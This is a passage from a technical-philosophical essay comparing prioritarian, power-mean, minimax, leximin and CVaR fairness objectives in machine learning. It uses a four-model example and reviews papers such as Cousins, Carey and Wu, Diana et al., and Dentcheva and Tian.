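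In training, the formula acts as a set of weights that change as the groups' benefits change. Most learning algorithms adjust a model in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little. With a concave function, the algorithm multiplies each group's influence on the next step by w(b), where b is that group's current benefit. If g is the logarithm, then w(b) = 1/b, so at Model 1 a gain to C has a weight of 2.5 and a gain to A has a weight of about 1.05, and C's extra weight shrinks as its benefit rises.

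The method needs benefits that can take more than two values. If each person's benefit is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the sum is g(1) times the number of correct predictions plus g(0) times the number of wrong ones. Every increasing g then ranks models by accuracy, as a utilitarian objective does. A concave g changes the ranking only when the designer applies it to group averages, as in the table of four models, or to a graded loss.

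### How much priority

Square roots and logarithms are both increasing and strictly concave, but they lead to different choices.

| | Sum of benefits | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.25 | 2.556 | −1.073 |
| Model 2 | 2.16 | 2.536 | −1.030 |
| Model 3 | 1.92 | 2.399 | −1.346 |
| Model 4 | 1.50 | 2.121 | −2.079 |

With square roots, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 gives C a gain of 0.116 and A and B a combined loss of 0.135, so Model 1 is still better. With logarithms, the gain is 0.336 and the combined loss is 0.294, so Model 2 is better. A commitment to prioritarianism therefore doesn't determine which model to use. The designer also has to make a moral choice about how concave the function should be.

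Parfit does not think prioritarianism specifies how much extra weight to give benefits to the worse off. Large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and people have to judge what is large enough.

We can at least test that judgement against cases. Parfit discusses an example of Thomas Nagel's, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a serious health condition. The family can move to a city, where the ill child would get treatment, or to a suburb, which would be better for the healthy child. Parfit gives the healthy and the ill child well-being of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30. It also has the higher total if we sum the square roots of well-being (8.00 against 7.63) or the logarithms (5.42 against 5.30). Anyone who is sure that the family should move to the city, for the ill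 child's sake, needs a more concave function than the logarithm. The function −1/b is only just concave enough, with sums of −0.150 for the city and −0.151 for the suburb. Among the four models, it selects Model 2.

This inference depends on where zero lies. If a life at 8 on Parfit's scale contained no well-being, the children would have 12 and 2 in the city and 17 and 1 in the suburb, and logarithms would then favour the city. Functions such as the logarithm therefore need a true zero, as the generalised entropy index does.

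Another approach is to set the degree of priority from empirical findings about people's attitudes, as Lumer does. Such findings can show how much priority people give to those who have less, but we would still need a further argument that they are right to give that much, and that their attitudes about one good also apply to the accuracy of a model.

### Axioms and power means

Axioms can narrow down the shape of the function, even if they leave its strength open. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Cyrus Cousins starts from seven conditions on any score that summarises the benefits, or the losses, of several groups:

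- Monotonicity: the score rises if some group's value rises and no group's value falls.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which group has which value, provided that the groups' population weights move with the values.
- Continuity: small changes in the values do not make the ranking jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: groups that fare the same under two models do not affect how the models rank. This is separability.
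- Independence of common scale: multiplying every value by the same number does not change the ranking.
- Multiplicative linearity: doubling every value doubles the score.
- Unit scale: if every group has a value of 1, the score is 1.

The first five are standard in welfare economics, and together they imply that g is a logarithm or a power. The last two, which Cousins adds, turn the score into a power mean:

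Mₚ = (Σ wᵢ · sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the value for group i, wᵢ is its share of the population, and p is the only free parameter. At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks models in the same order as the sum of logarithms. When the values are benefits, the Pigou-Dalton principle rules out any p above 1, and a lower p gives more priority to the worse off. In the limit as p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest benefit counts.

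A power mean is on the same scale as the values themselves, which makes it easier to interpret than a sum of logarithms. It is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. With p = 0, it is 0.699 for Model 1 and 0.709 for Model 2. Model 1 has the higher average benefit, at 0.75 compared with 0.72, but inequality puts its power mean 0.051 below that average, compared with 0.011 for Model 2.

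Dividing that amount by the average gives the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality. An egalitarian could therefore adopt the same objective and describe it as average benefit with a deduction for inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every prioritarian ranking can be described this way. Whether an objective counts as prioritarian or egalitarian therefore depends on the reasons for choosing it as well as on the formula.

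Independence of common scale is the condition most open to dispute. It requires the relative weight of two people to depend only on the ratio of their benefits. Lumer argues that exponential functions, which violate this condition, fit prioritarian intuitions particularly well. With g(b) = −e^(−κb), the relative weight of two people depends on the difference between their benefits, so the designer does not need to find a true zero but still has to choose κ. Among the four models, the selected model changes from Model 1 to Model 2 when κ rises above about 1.2.

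### Minimising malfare and maximising welfare

Most learning algorithms minimise losses, and a person's benefit can be defined as minus their loss at two points in the family of power means. Maximising the average benefit is then the same as minimising the average loss, and maximising the smallest benefit is the same as minimising the largest loss. The definition fails between these two points because power means there require values that are not negative.

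Defining benefit as β − loss, where β is a constant, can fix this problem, but the choice of β is arbitrary and affects the result. In the table of four models, β = 1 and the logarithmic objective selects Model 2. Setting β = 2 raises every benefit by 1, which brings the ratios between groups closer to 1, and the logarithmic objective then selects Model 1. As β grows without limit, every power mean approaches the utilitarian average. For losses with no upper limit, such as squared error, no value of β guarantees that all benefits stay positive.

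Cousins allows only straight-line conversions between losses and benefits. Curved conversions would make maximising welfare equivalent to minimising malfare, but sample estimates of a curved function of an average are biased. Cousins concludes that no straight-line conversion makes the two objectives equivalent in general, except at the utilitarian and worst-case ends. Cousins instead proposes minimising a power mean of the losses directly, with p above 1 so that larger losses count more than proportionately.

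| | Selects Model 1 | Selects Model 2 | Selects Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (power mean of benefits) | p from 1 down to 0.23 | p from 0.23 down to −8.7 | p below −8.7 |
| Malfare (power mean of losses) | p from 1 to 1.34 | p from 1.34 to 6.3 | p above 6.3 |

Both families fit the definition of prioritarianism when losses lie between 0 and 1, because −(1 − b)ᵖ is an increasing and strictly concave function of b for any p above 1. They differ in where on the scale they give priority, as can be seen by comparing the weight of a small gain to the worse off of two people with the weight of the same gain to the better off.

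| Benefits of the two people | Logarithmic welfare | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 2 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Squared loss distinguishes most sharply among people who already do very well and barely distinguishes among the very worst off. Suppose a designer can raise one person from 0.05 to 0.07 or another from 0.10 to 0.13. To maximise logarithmic welfare, the designer would help the first person, but to minimise squared loss, they would help the second, whose gain is larger.

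A higher power does not solve the problem. The designer would need a power of about 14 to give the person at 0.05 twice the weight of the person at 0.10. That power would also give someone at 0.05 about 4,200 times the weight of someone at 0.50, compared with 10 times under logarithmic welfare.

Cousins is right that there is no neutral way to turn a loss into a benefit, but working with losses directly also involves a choice, because it puts the zero of the scale at a perfect prediction. A prioritarian mainly concerned about people near the bottom has good reason to prefer a welfare function, if there is a defensible way to define having no benefit. An exponential function is a compromise, because minimising the sum of e^(κ·loss) selects the same model as maximising the exponential welfare function, whatever the value of β, and the ratio of the weights of two people 0.05 apart is the same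 anywhere on the scale.

### Estimating the objective from a sample

Malfare has an advantage when a designer has to estimate it from a sample. Cousins proves that if losses lie between 0 and r, and the designer has m examples from each of g groups, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated malfare of a given model differs from the true value by no more than

r · √( ln(2g/δ) / (2m) )

With three groups, 1,000 examples from each and losses between 0 and 1, the bound on the error in estimated malfare is about 0.049 at a probability of 95 per cent. With 10,000 examples from each group, it is about 0.015. The bound does not depend on p, so giving greater priority to worse-off groups does not require more data. This is because, for p of 1 or more, the error in malfare is at most the largest error in the groups' estimated losses.

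A welfare function that prioritises the worst off by being very steep near zero responds as strongly to small errors there as to small gains. Suppose everyone in one group has a benefit of 1, while in an equally weighted second group one person in a hundred has a benefit of 1 and the rest have 0. If welfare is the geometric mean of the groups' averages, it is √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. A sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody with a benefit, in which case the group's estimated average and the welfare score are both 0. The average is then off by 0.01, but the welfare score is off by 0.1.

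The bound covers the evaluation of one fixed model. Choosing among many models is harder, because some will look good on the sample by luck. Cousins trained linear classifiers on a standard dataset of US adults to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with five racial groups and values of p from 1 to 32. The population was 85 per cent white, and with p = 1 the classifier did poorly for the smaller and traditionally marginalised groups. Higher values of p generally raised the training losses of white and Asian people and lowered those of the others. The Black group, at 9.6 per cent of the population, benefited first, followed by the Native American group, which was under 1 per cent and had even higher losses.

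Performance on new data also generally improved for the groups with high losses. But the gap between training and test results widened as p rose, because the classifier depended increasingly on data from a few hundred people. A prioritarian objective gives more weight to small, badly served groups, and the data are often least informative about these groups.

### Weighting by rank

Baumann and colleagues include prioritarianism among the patterns of justice in their framework, but with a different formula. For two groups, their rule is to maximise

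k · (average benefit of the worse-off group) + (average benefit of the better-off group)

with k greater than 1. If one extends it to three groups by multiplying only the lowest benefit by k, it selects Model 2 once k passes the same 1.56 as for a planner who favours C, and Model 3 when k is above 7.

Under this rule, the weight of a gain depends on a group's rank. If the groups are at 0.90 and 0.95, a gain to the first counts k times as much as a gain to the second, although both are doing well. If they are at 0.04 and 0.05, a gain to the second has a weight of only 1, although that group is doing terribly. This is not priority by Parfit's definition, because the weight depends on a comparison with another group.

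With three or more groups, the rule also violates separability. Let k be 2, and suppose that A and B have 0.50 and 0.71 under the first model and 0.60 each under the second, while C has the same level under both. If C is at 0.90, the first model scores 2.61 and the second 2.70, so the second ranks higher. If C is at 0.10, the scores are 1.41 and 1.40, so the first ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on C's level, even though the choice of model does not affect C. A sum of logarithms ranks the second model higher whatever C's level.

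For two groups, the rule is an example of what economists call a generalised Gini ranking, which attaches fixed weights to positions from worst off to best off. The gap penalty on average loss has the same structure as long as no weight is negative. One could defend such weights on the grounds that the relatively worse off have a stronger claim within a given society, whatever their absolute level. But this view is about relative position, so a designer who adopts it should expect how C fares to affect choices between A and B.

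### A federated objective with two labels

In federated learning, several data holders, called clients, train a model together without sharing their records. The clients might be hospitals, for example. The usual method, FedAvg, minimises the clients' average loss, weighted by how much data each has, so it can produce a model that works badly for some clients.

Tian Li and colleagues proposed an alternative called q-FFL in 2019. It minimises a weighted sum of the clients' losses, each raised to the power q + 1. When q is 0, this is a weighted average loss, and as q grows without limit, only the largest loss counts. In each training step, a client's influence is proportional to its loss raised to the power q. If the three groups in Model 1 were clients and q were 1, C's loss of 0.60 would give it twelve times the influence of A, whose loss is 0.05.

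*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Carey and Wu, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues classified q-FFL as a trade-off between egalitarianism and utilitarianism. Carey and Wu prefer to call it a trade-off between utilitarianism and Rawls's difference principle, partly because of how it behaves at the two extremes of q.

Carey and Wu are right about the extremes, but for any positive and finite q, the objective is better described as prioritarian, provided that a client's loss measures how badly off it is. The objective ranks models as a power mean of losses with p = q + 1 does. It is separable and continuous, and it favours transfers from better-off to worse-off clients. It contains no term for the gap between clients, so a fall in one client's loss is an improvement even if the gap widens. Unlike the difference principle, it lets a large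 enough gain to other clients outweigh harm to the worst off. Carey and Wu consider only egalitarianism, utilitarianism, desert and the difference principle, not prioritarianism.

### Risk aversion behind a veil of ignorance

A concave function can also come from a different argument altogether. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, ask a designer to imagine being one of the people a model will affect, without knowing which one. The thought experiment comes from Rawls, though they combine it with an equal chance of being anybody. They assume that a person with benefit b gets utility bᵅ, with α between 0 and 1, and measure a model's fairness by the expected utility of a randomly chosen person:

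(1/n) · Σ bᵢᵅ

A value of α below 1 represents risk aversion. A risk-averse person would prefer a guaranteed benefit of 0.5 to an even chance of 0 or 1.

In one of Heidari and colleagues' examples, Model A gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and Model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Model A scores better on an inequality index. Model D scores better on Heidari and colleagues' measure, because four people do considerably better and one does very slightly worse. A prioritarian would normally prefer D too, and the measure's formula has the same form as a prioritarian sum.

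Heidari and colleagues give a different reason than prioritarians do, though. They hold that an extra unit of benefit adds less utility for someone who already has a lot. Parfit calls this diminishing marginal utility, and a utilitarian can accept it. On the Priority View, utility itself has diminishing moral importance, so benefits to the badly off matter more morally.

The two reasons can lead to different models. Suppose that well-being is the square root of benefit. Model 1 then has the highest total well-being in the table of four models. A prioritarian would apply a second concave function to well-being before adding it up, and would choose Model 2 if that function were the logarithm. The two reasons also need different evidence. Studies of how people handle risk could help to settle α, but not how much more the badly off matter. If people turned out to be neutral about risk, the argument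 from the veil would support the plain utilitarian sum, but a prioritarian would have no reason to change position.

The veil of ignorance can lead to different formulas. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* models the veil as a game in which one player designs a world and a hostile opponent decides whom the designer becomes. If the opponent can choose freely, they pick the worst-off person, so the designer maximises the lowest benefit. Restricting the opponent leads to milder rules. For example, if the opponent can only decide which of three people get chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, they give the largest chance to the worst off, and the designer maximises a sum of benefits weighted by rank. If the designer has a fixed, equal chance of becoming anyone, averaging a concave function of benefit leads back to the power means.

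Heidari and colleagues minimise ordinary prediction loss among the models that score at least τ on their measure. They do not maximise the measure itself because it counts a favourable prediction as a benefit, so the maximum would be to give everyone the most favourable prediction possible. In experiments on data about reoffending and neighbourhood crime rates, raising τ reduced inequality between individuals but also reduced accuracy. On the crime data, the algorithm reached high values of τ mainly by adding a large constant to every prediction. This raises everyone's benefit score without specifically helping those at the bottom, which suggests that the result depended more on how they defined benefit than on concavity.

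### One objective tuned to four principles

Carey and Wu propose a federated method, UDJ-FL, that is meant to implement any of four principles through a change of settings. Each client first trains its own model and uses it to estimate how noisy its data are, that is, how much uncertainty would remain however well one trained a model. Blurred images, for instance, would give a high score. If vᵢ is this noise score and ℓᵢ is the client's loss, the general objective is to minimise

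Σ vᵢ^γ · ℓᵢ^s

where γ and the exponent s depend on the principle. (Carey and Wu write s as a product of two parameters.) Clients with noisy data count as the least advantaged, an assumption about initial advantage that is open to question.

- Utilitarian: γ = −1 and s = 1, so each loss is divided by the client's noise score.
- Egalitarian: γ = 1 and s = 1, so each loss is multiplied by it.
- Rawls's difference principle: γ = 1 and s is large. The experiments used s = 6.
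- Desert: γ = 0 and s differs between clients, with the aim of giving better performance to those with clearer data.

The first two settings are weighted sums of losses. The "utilitarian" setting weights clients unequally, and the "egalitarian" setting contains no measure of inequality. The "Rawlsian" setting has a prioritarian exponent, but its weights also depend on how noisy a client's data are, regardless of how well the model serves that client. The printed formula for desert has a negative exponent, which would reward higher losses. This is presumably a mistake, since the trained models were very accurate for the clients with clear data.

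Carey and Wu tested the method with five clients and a small neural network on two image sets, handwritten digits and traffic signs. They varied the share of ambiguous digits, or of signs obscured by lens glare, from client to client. The table shows the average accuracies on the traffic signs, in per cent. The last column is the standard deviation of the five clients' accuracies.

| Setting | Overall | Client with noisiest data | Client with clearest data | Spread |
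|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 97.7 | 93.6 | 97.1 | 1.8 |
| UDJ-FL, utilitarian | 98.6 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 1.0 |
| UDJ-FL, egalitarian | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 0.9 |
| UDJ-FL, Rawlsian | 85.3 | 87.5 | 75.1 | 5.4 |
| UDJ-FL, desert | 89.4 | 46.3 | 98.3 | 22.2 |

Carey and Wu conclude that UDJ-FL achieves all four principles. The utilitarian setting did have the highest overall accuracy on the traffic signs. The egalitarian setting had the smallest spread among the methods they group as egalitarian. But q-FFL's training algorithm with q = 0, which they group as utilitarian, had a smaller spread (0.6).

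The Rawlsian result is the least convincing. The measure of success takes the noisiest client's change in accuracy relative to FedAvg and subtracts the average change of the other clients. UDJ-FL scored 8.3, the best of any method, but only because the other clients lost about 14 points on average while the noisiest client lost about 6. The noisiest client also did slightly worse than under FedAvg on the handwritten digits (86.6 against 87.3 per cent). Under a rival method that minimises the largest client loss, that client reached 91.2 per cent on the digits and 95.7 per cent on the traffic signs.

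The objective is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Any objective that increases with every client's loss favours a model with lower losses for everyone, and FedAvg had found a model that was more accurate for the noisiest client and, on average, for the others. Higher accuracy doesn't always mean lower loss, but the training algorithm probably stopped well short of the best solution. Carey and Wu acknowledge that the approximation it uses to set step sizes can lead to worse models. Raising losses to a high power gives the worst-served clients more weight in the objective, but they benefit only if the algorithm can find a model that serves them better.

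## Maximin objectives: training for the worst-off

Maximin ranks models by the benefit of whoever does worst. In the table of four models, the lowest benefits are 0.40, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.50, so maximin selects Model 3. It is the limit of the power means as p goes to minus infinity. Its best-known defence comes from Rawls and rests on the terms on which free and equal people could agree to live together, rather than on treating maximin as an extreme form of priority.

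### The difference principle

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) applies Rawls's two principles of justice to fairness metrics. The first principle gives everyone the same claim to a set of basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". This last condition is the difference principle. If the requirements conflict, liberties come first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the difference principle.

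Rawls's most famous argument for the difference principle imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls thought they would follow the maximin rule and choose the arrangement with the best worst outcome. He thought the rule suited this choice because the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, have little need for more than the minimum they can secure, and could otherwise end up with a life they could not accept. He did not think it was a good rule for uncertain choices in general.

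The economist John Harsanyi replied that rational people behind the veil would maximise their expected utility, which leads to utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson has also argued that the parties would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, answer that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming in his models that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group choosing together.

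Rawls's other argument depends less on attitudes to risk. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls thinks fair terms of cooperation should benefit everyone compared with an equal division, rather than with whatever unequal situation they are already in. If Model 4 represents equal division, with 0.50 for each group, then group C can object to Model 1, which leaves it with 0.40. Models 2 and 3 both pass this test. To prefer Model 3 to Model 2, one must also hold that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off, as A and B would if the designer moved from Model 3 to Model 2.

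### Minimising the highest group loss

The usual translation replaces the least-advantaged members of society with the group that has the highest average loss. The designer looks for the model h that achieves

min over h of [ max over k of εₖ(h) ]

where εₖ(h) is the average loss in group k. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, gave an algorithm for this problem and proved that it works under certain conditions.

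A designer could instead train a separate model for each group, which would give every group the lowest loss it can have. Diana and colleagues prefer a single model because groups can overlap (a black woman belongs to at least two) and because the law may forbid lenders and insurers from using race or sex as an input. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) adds that in a single model, data about other groups can partly make up for a small group's lack of data.

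The algorithm is a game between two players, a regulator who sets weights on the groups and a learner who fits models:

1. The regulator gives each group a weight λₖ equal to its share of the population.
2. The learner fits the model with the lowest weighted loss, Σ λₖ·εₖ(h). This is ordinary training on reweighted data.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by e^(η·εₖ), where η is a step size, so the weights of groups with high losses grow fastest.
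4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The final result is a randomised model, which picks one of the T fitted models with equal probability.

Suppose the learner can choose only among the four models in the table, and η is 1. In the first round the weights are equal, so the learner picks Model 1. C's loss of 0.60 then multiplies its weight by 1.82, compared with 1.05 for A and 1.11 for B, so C now has 46 per cent of the weight. The learner switches to Model 2 and stays with it until C has about 81 per cent of the weight. From the ninth round on, it picks Model 3. After 100 rounds, the randomised model uses Model 3 with 92 per cent probability, and C's expected loss is 0.405, close to the 0.400 it would have under Model 3 alone.

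Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups, ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group loss within ε of the lowest possible value. For three groups, that is about 220 rounds for ε = 0.05 and about 5,500 for ε = 0.01. The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model for the given weights in every round. This is realistic for linear regression but not for minimising the number of wrong classifications, where the learner has to substitute a smoother loss.

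Their second algorithm minimises the average loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a ceiling γ. In the example, a ceiling of 0.40 leads to Model 3 and a ceiling of 0.44 to Model 2. By trying several ceilings, a designer can see how much the average loss rises with each improvement for the worst-off group.

### Results on real data

In 2021, Diana and colleagues tested these algorithms on six datasets. In one, the task was to predict violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities. Ordinary linear regression had the highest error for communities where black residents were the largest group and the lowest for those where white residents were. The minimax algorithm reduced the highest group error to just under 0.02, at which point three of the groups had nearly the same error. Such near-ties are common because once the worst-off group's loss has fallen to the level of another group's,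 reducing either one further usually raises the other.

On COMPAS, a dataset of 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to about 0.325. An algorithm that forces errors to be equal gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39. Both results are for the training data, so they show that the minimax algorithm solves its optimisation problem well but are weaker evidence of how the groups would fare once a court used the model.

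The results on held-out data were encouraging, though the tests had little to do with social groups. On network connection data grouped by protocol type, the highest group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on held-out data. Diana and colleagues also show that the possible gap between training and held-out error depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, so a small gap with groups of several thousand does not imply a small gap with a group of fifty.

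Minimax is trivial when the loss is the false positive rate, because a model that predicts nobody will reoffend has a false positive rate of 0 in every group. A ceiling on each group's rate is more useful. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst-off group. A ceiling of 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, while pushing the rate to 0 gave an overall error of 0.44.

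Minimax group loss has since become a standard problem. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) uses it, with artificial data, to compare the speed of general-purpose solvers. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines it with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one person. Private training often makes models less fair. The paper's algorithm adapts how often it samples each group and how much that group's examples can influence the model, which gave higher worst-group accuracy than competing methods without lowering overall accuracy.

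### Why flexible models gain nothing

Minimax training can also make no difference. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a fairness toolkit of the same name, reports that sufficiently flexible models, such as boosted trees, random forests and deep networks, already tend to be the best available for each group. Minimax training then gives results indistinguishable from those of ordinary training. The paper credits this observation to Harvineet Singh and colleagues.

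In a toy example from Morgenstern and Roth, a rule that cannot use group membership has to mispredict either the majority or the minority, but a flexible model that can use it, or infer it from other features, predicts everyone correctly. In general, if one model has the lowest possible loss in every group, it also has the lowest weighted loss whatever the weights are, so the learner will fit the same model however much the regulator raises a group's weight.

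Flexible models can also fit their training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then 0, so there is nothing to reweight, but the groups may still fare unequally on new data. In one of Delaney and colleagues' tests, a decision tree was 100 per cent accurate in training, with no gap between groups in true positive rates. On new data, its accuracy was 81 per cent and the gap was 8.8 percentage points.

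The exception is when the groups depend on the outcome the model predicts. Suppose people are grouped by sex and by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Even a very flexible model cannot identify each person's group with certainty, because earnings are what it has to predict. If it predicts high earnings more readily, it becomes more accurate for high earners and less accurate for everyone else, so the weights matter again. Delaney and colleagues tested this case with boosted trees. The table shows accuracies on new data, in per cent.

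| | Lowest accuracy in any group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6 | 86.6 |
| Minimax training | 77.9 | 84.1 |
| OxonFair | 80.5 | 84.6 |

OxonFair leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for a separate decision threshold for each sex, using data the model has not trained on. That is probably why it did better here. With minimax training, the lowest group accuracy was 85.2 per cent on the training data but about seven points lower on new data. This is only one dataset, but the result suggests that adjusting a good model after training can help the worst-off group at least as much as changing its training objective.

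If a flexible model still performs badly for one group, the likely causes are too little data, noisy records or features that carry little information about that group. Changing the objective fixes none of these. Rigobon's experiments are consistent with this, since more complex models sometimes improved both the average result and the worst-off person's result.

### Breaking ties upward

Suppose a group's outcomes are pure chance, so its error rate is 0.5 under every model. If no other group has a higher error rate under any model, maximin ranks all the models equally, however much their error rates for the other groups differ.

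Leximin solves this problem by breaking ties. It first compares the worst-off group under each of two models. If these groups fare equally well, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* turned this rule into a training goal and noted that earlier work on minimax group error mostly did not specify how to choose between several minimax models.

Diana and colleagues break ties by choosing the minimax model with the lowest average loss, which may not be the model leximin would choose. Suppose model A gives three groups benefits of 0.95, 0.62 and 0.60, and model B gives them 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60. Model A wins on the average, but leximin selects model B because its second worst-off group has 0.70 rather than 0.62. Using the average to break ties applies a utilitarian rule to every group except the worst-off.

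Exact ties are rare when a designer estimates losses from data, so a practical version of leximin has to treat losses as equal if they are close enough. If every group's loss is a strictly convex function of the model's parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat stretches), at most one model minimises the highest loss, so leximin has no ties to break and selects the same model as maximin.

### The worst-off fraction

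Minimising the highest group loss requires the designer to know who belongs to which group. Conditional value at risk does not. It is the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of the population, whoever they are:

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[(ℓ − t)₊] }

Here (ℓ − t)₊ is the amount by which a person's loss exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the three highest losses among ten people are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and α is 0.2. The worst-off fifth have an average loss of 0.8. The formula gives the same answer at t = 0.7, where only one person's loss exceeds t, by 0.2. The average excess over all ten people is 0.02, dividing by α makes it 0.1, and adding t gives 0.8.

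Conditional value at risk equals the average loss when α is 1 and approaches the highest individual loss as α approaches 0. If everyone in a group has the group's average loss, minimizing conditional value at risk selects Model 3 in the example for α below about 0.44, Model 2 for α between about 0.44 and 0.70, and Model 1 above that.

Conditional value at risk, the average loss among the worst-off fraction α of people, can favour a less accurate model only if losses are graded. If every loss is 0 or 1 and a share e of the predictions is wrong, it equals e/α, or 1 if e is larger than α, so it never prefers a less accurate model to a more accurate one. The people with the highest losses also include those whose records are wrong. An objective based on the worst individual losses tends to concentrate on these mistakes, whereas a designer who knows the groups can reduce their effect to some extent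 by averaging losses within each group.

Rigobon goes furthest in this direction by applying maximin to individuals. Statisticians often discard outliers as noise, but for Rigobon's Rawlsian designer they are the measure of how good the model is. To connect this position with utilitarianism, Rigobon proposes minimising

(1/λ) · log( (1/n) · Σ e^(λ·ℓᵢ) )

which approaches the average loss as λ goes to 0 and the highest loss as λ grows without limit. For any λ in between, it ranks models in the same way as the exponential welfare function discussed earlier. Applied to the three groups' average losses, it selects Model 3 only when λ is above about 15.

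### Coherent risk measures

Conditional value at risk is what financial mathematicians call a coherent risk measure. Such measures satisfy four conditions: raising losses never lowers the measure, multiplying all losses by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number, adding a constant to all losses adds that constant to the measure, and the measure of a weighted average of two sets of losses is never higher than the same weighted average of their separate measures. Minimising a coherent risk measure means minimising the average loss under the worst reweighting of the population from some permitted set. For conditional value at risk, the permitted reweightings are those that multiply nobody's weight by more than 1/α.

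Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, apply this theory to classification. They measure the risk for each group within each true outcome, combine the groups' risks, and then combine the results across outcomes. Conditional value at risk is one way to do the combining, but the method they use is the mean-semideviation. For two groups with population shares π₁ and π₂ and risks R₁ and R₂, it is

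π₁R₁ + π₂R₂ + κ·π₁π₂·|R₁ − R₂|

with κ between 0 and 1. This is an average plus a penalty on the gap, like the pluralist egalitarian's objective. The limit on κ ensures that neither group's weight is ever negative.

This objective is still very different from maximin. With two groups of equal size and κ = 1, the worse-off group gets three quarters of the weight. If that group makes up only 10 per cent of the population, it gets 19 per cent of the weight.

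Dentcheva and Tian compared their method with an ordinary linear classifier and several fairness methods over 100 runs on data about US adults' incomes. With three racial groups, the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate was 0.74 for the ordinary classifier and 0.88 for theirs, and overall prediction quality improved slightly. When they gave 20 per cent of the training records the wrong race, the ratio was still 0.87. They also trained models on Californian data about public health insurance and tested them in eight states. The average ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.82, although overall quality fell in Texas, Florida and Georgia.

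These are good results for an egalitarian, but a maximin designer would need to know the worst-off group's true positive rate, because the ratio can also rise if the best-off group does worse.

### The objection to absolute priority

In the move from Model 2 to Model 3, group C gains 0.04, while A loses 0.15 and B loses 0.13, so A and B together lose seven times as much as C gains. Maximin would still favour the move if C gained only 0.001. Prioritarians also care most about C, but they can judge the losses to A and B too large.

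Rawls did not intend his principle to apply to arbitrary sets of numbers. He thought that under just institutions the prospects of different classes tend to rise together, so choices like the one between Models 2 and 3 seldom arise. That may be true of economic systems, but it is little help to a designer who faces such a choice, because trade-offs between groups are common once training has removed the easily avoided errors.

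A better reply is that Rawls did not give absolute priority to the very worst off. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that philosophers generally interpret the difference principle as leximin, but Rawls meant it to maximise the total or average benefit of a wider least-advantaged group. Suppose this group consists of B and C. Their average benefit is 0.650 under Model 1, 0.655 under Model 2 and 0.610 under Model 3, so the principle selects Model 2. This is the same calculation as conditional value at risk with α at two thirds, which makes that objective a closer translation of Rawls than the minimax formula usually named after him. However, the same paper shows that several plausible definitions of the least-advantaged group lead back to something close to leximin if the resulting preferences must not form a cycle.

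A Rawlsian can also defend Model 3 directly. Even after their losses, A has 0.70 and B has 0.62, and both are better off than C. Choosing Model 2 would require C, which has the least, to accept even less so that A and B can have more. This argument is strong when the benefit is essential and C's position is dire. It is much weaker if the numbers are the accuracy of film recommendations, where nobody needs protection from a terrible outcome and everyone has something to gain above the minimum, so Rawls's own conditions for using maximin are not met.

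Other proposals also focus on the group with the strongest complaint but measure the complaint differently. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes minimax regret, which compares each group's loss with the lowest loss it could have had. It then proposes maximising the smallest relative improvement, which also accounts for each group's starting loss. If Model 4 is the starting point in the example and each group's lowest loss in the table is the best it could have, a group's relative improvement is the share of the possible reduction in loss that it receives.

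| | Highest loss | Highest regret | Lowest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Model 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

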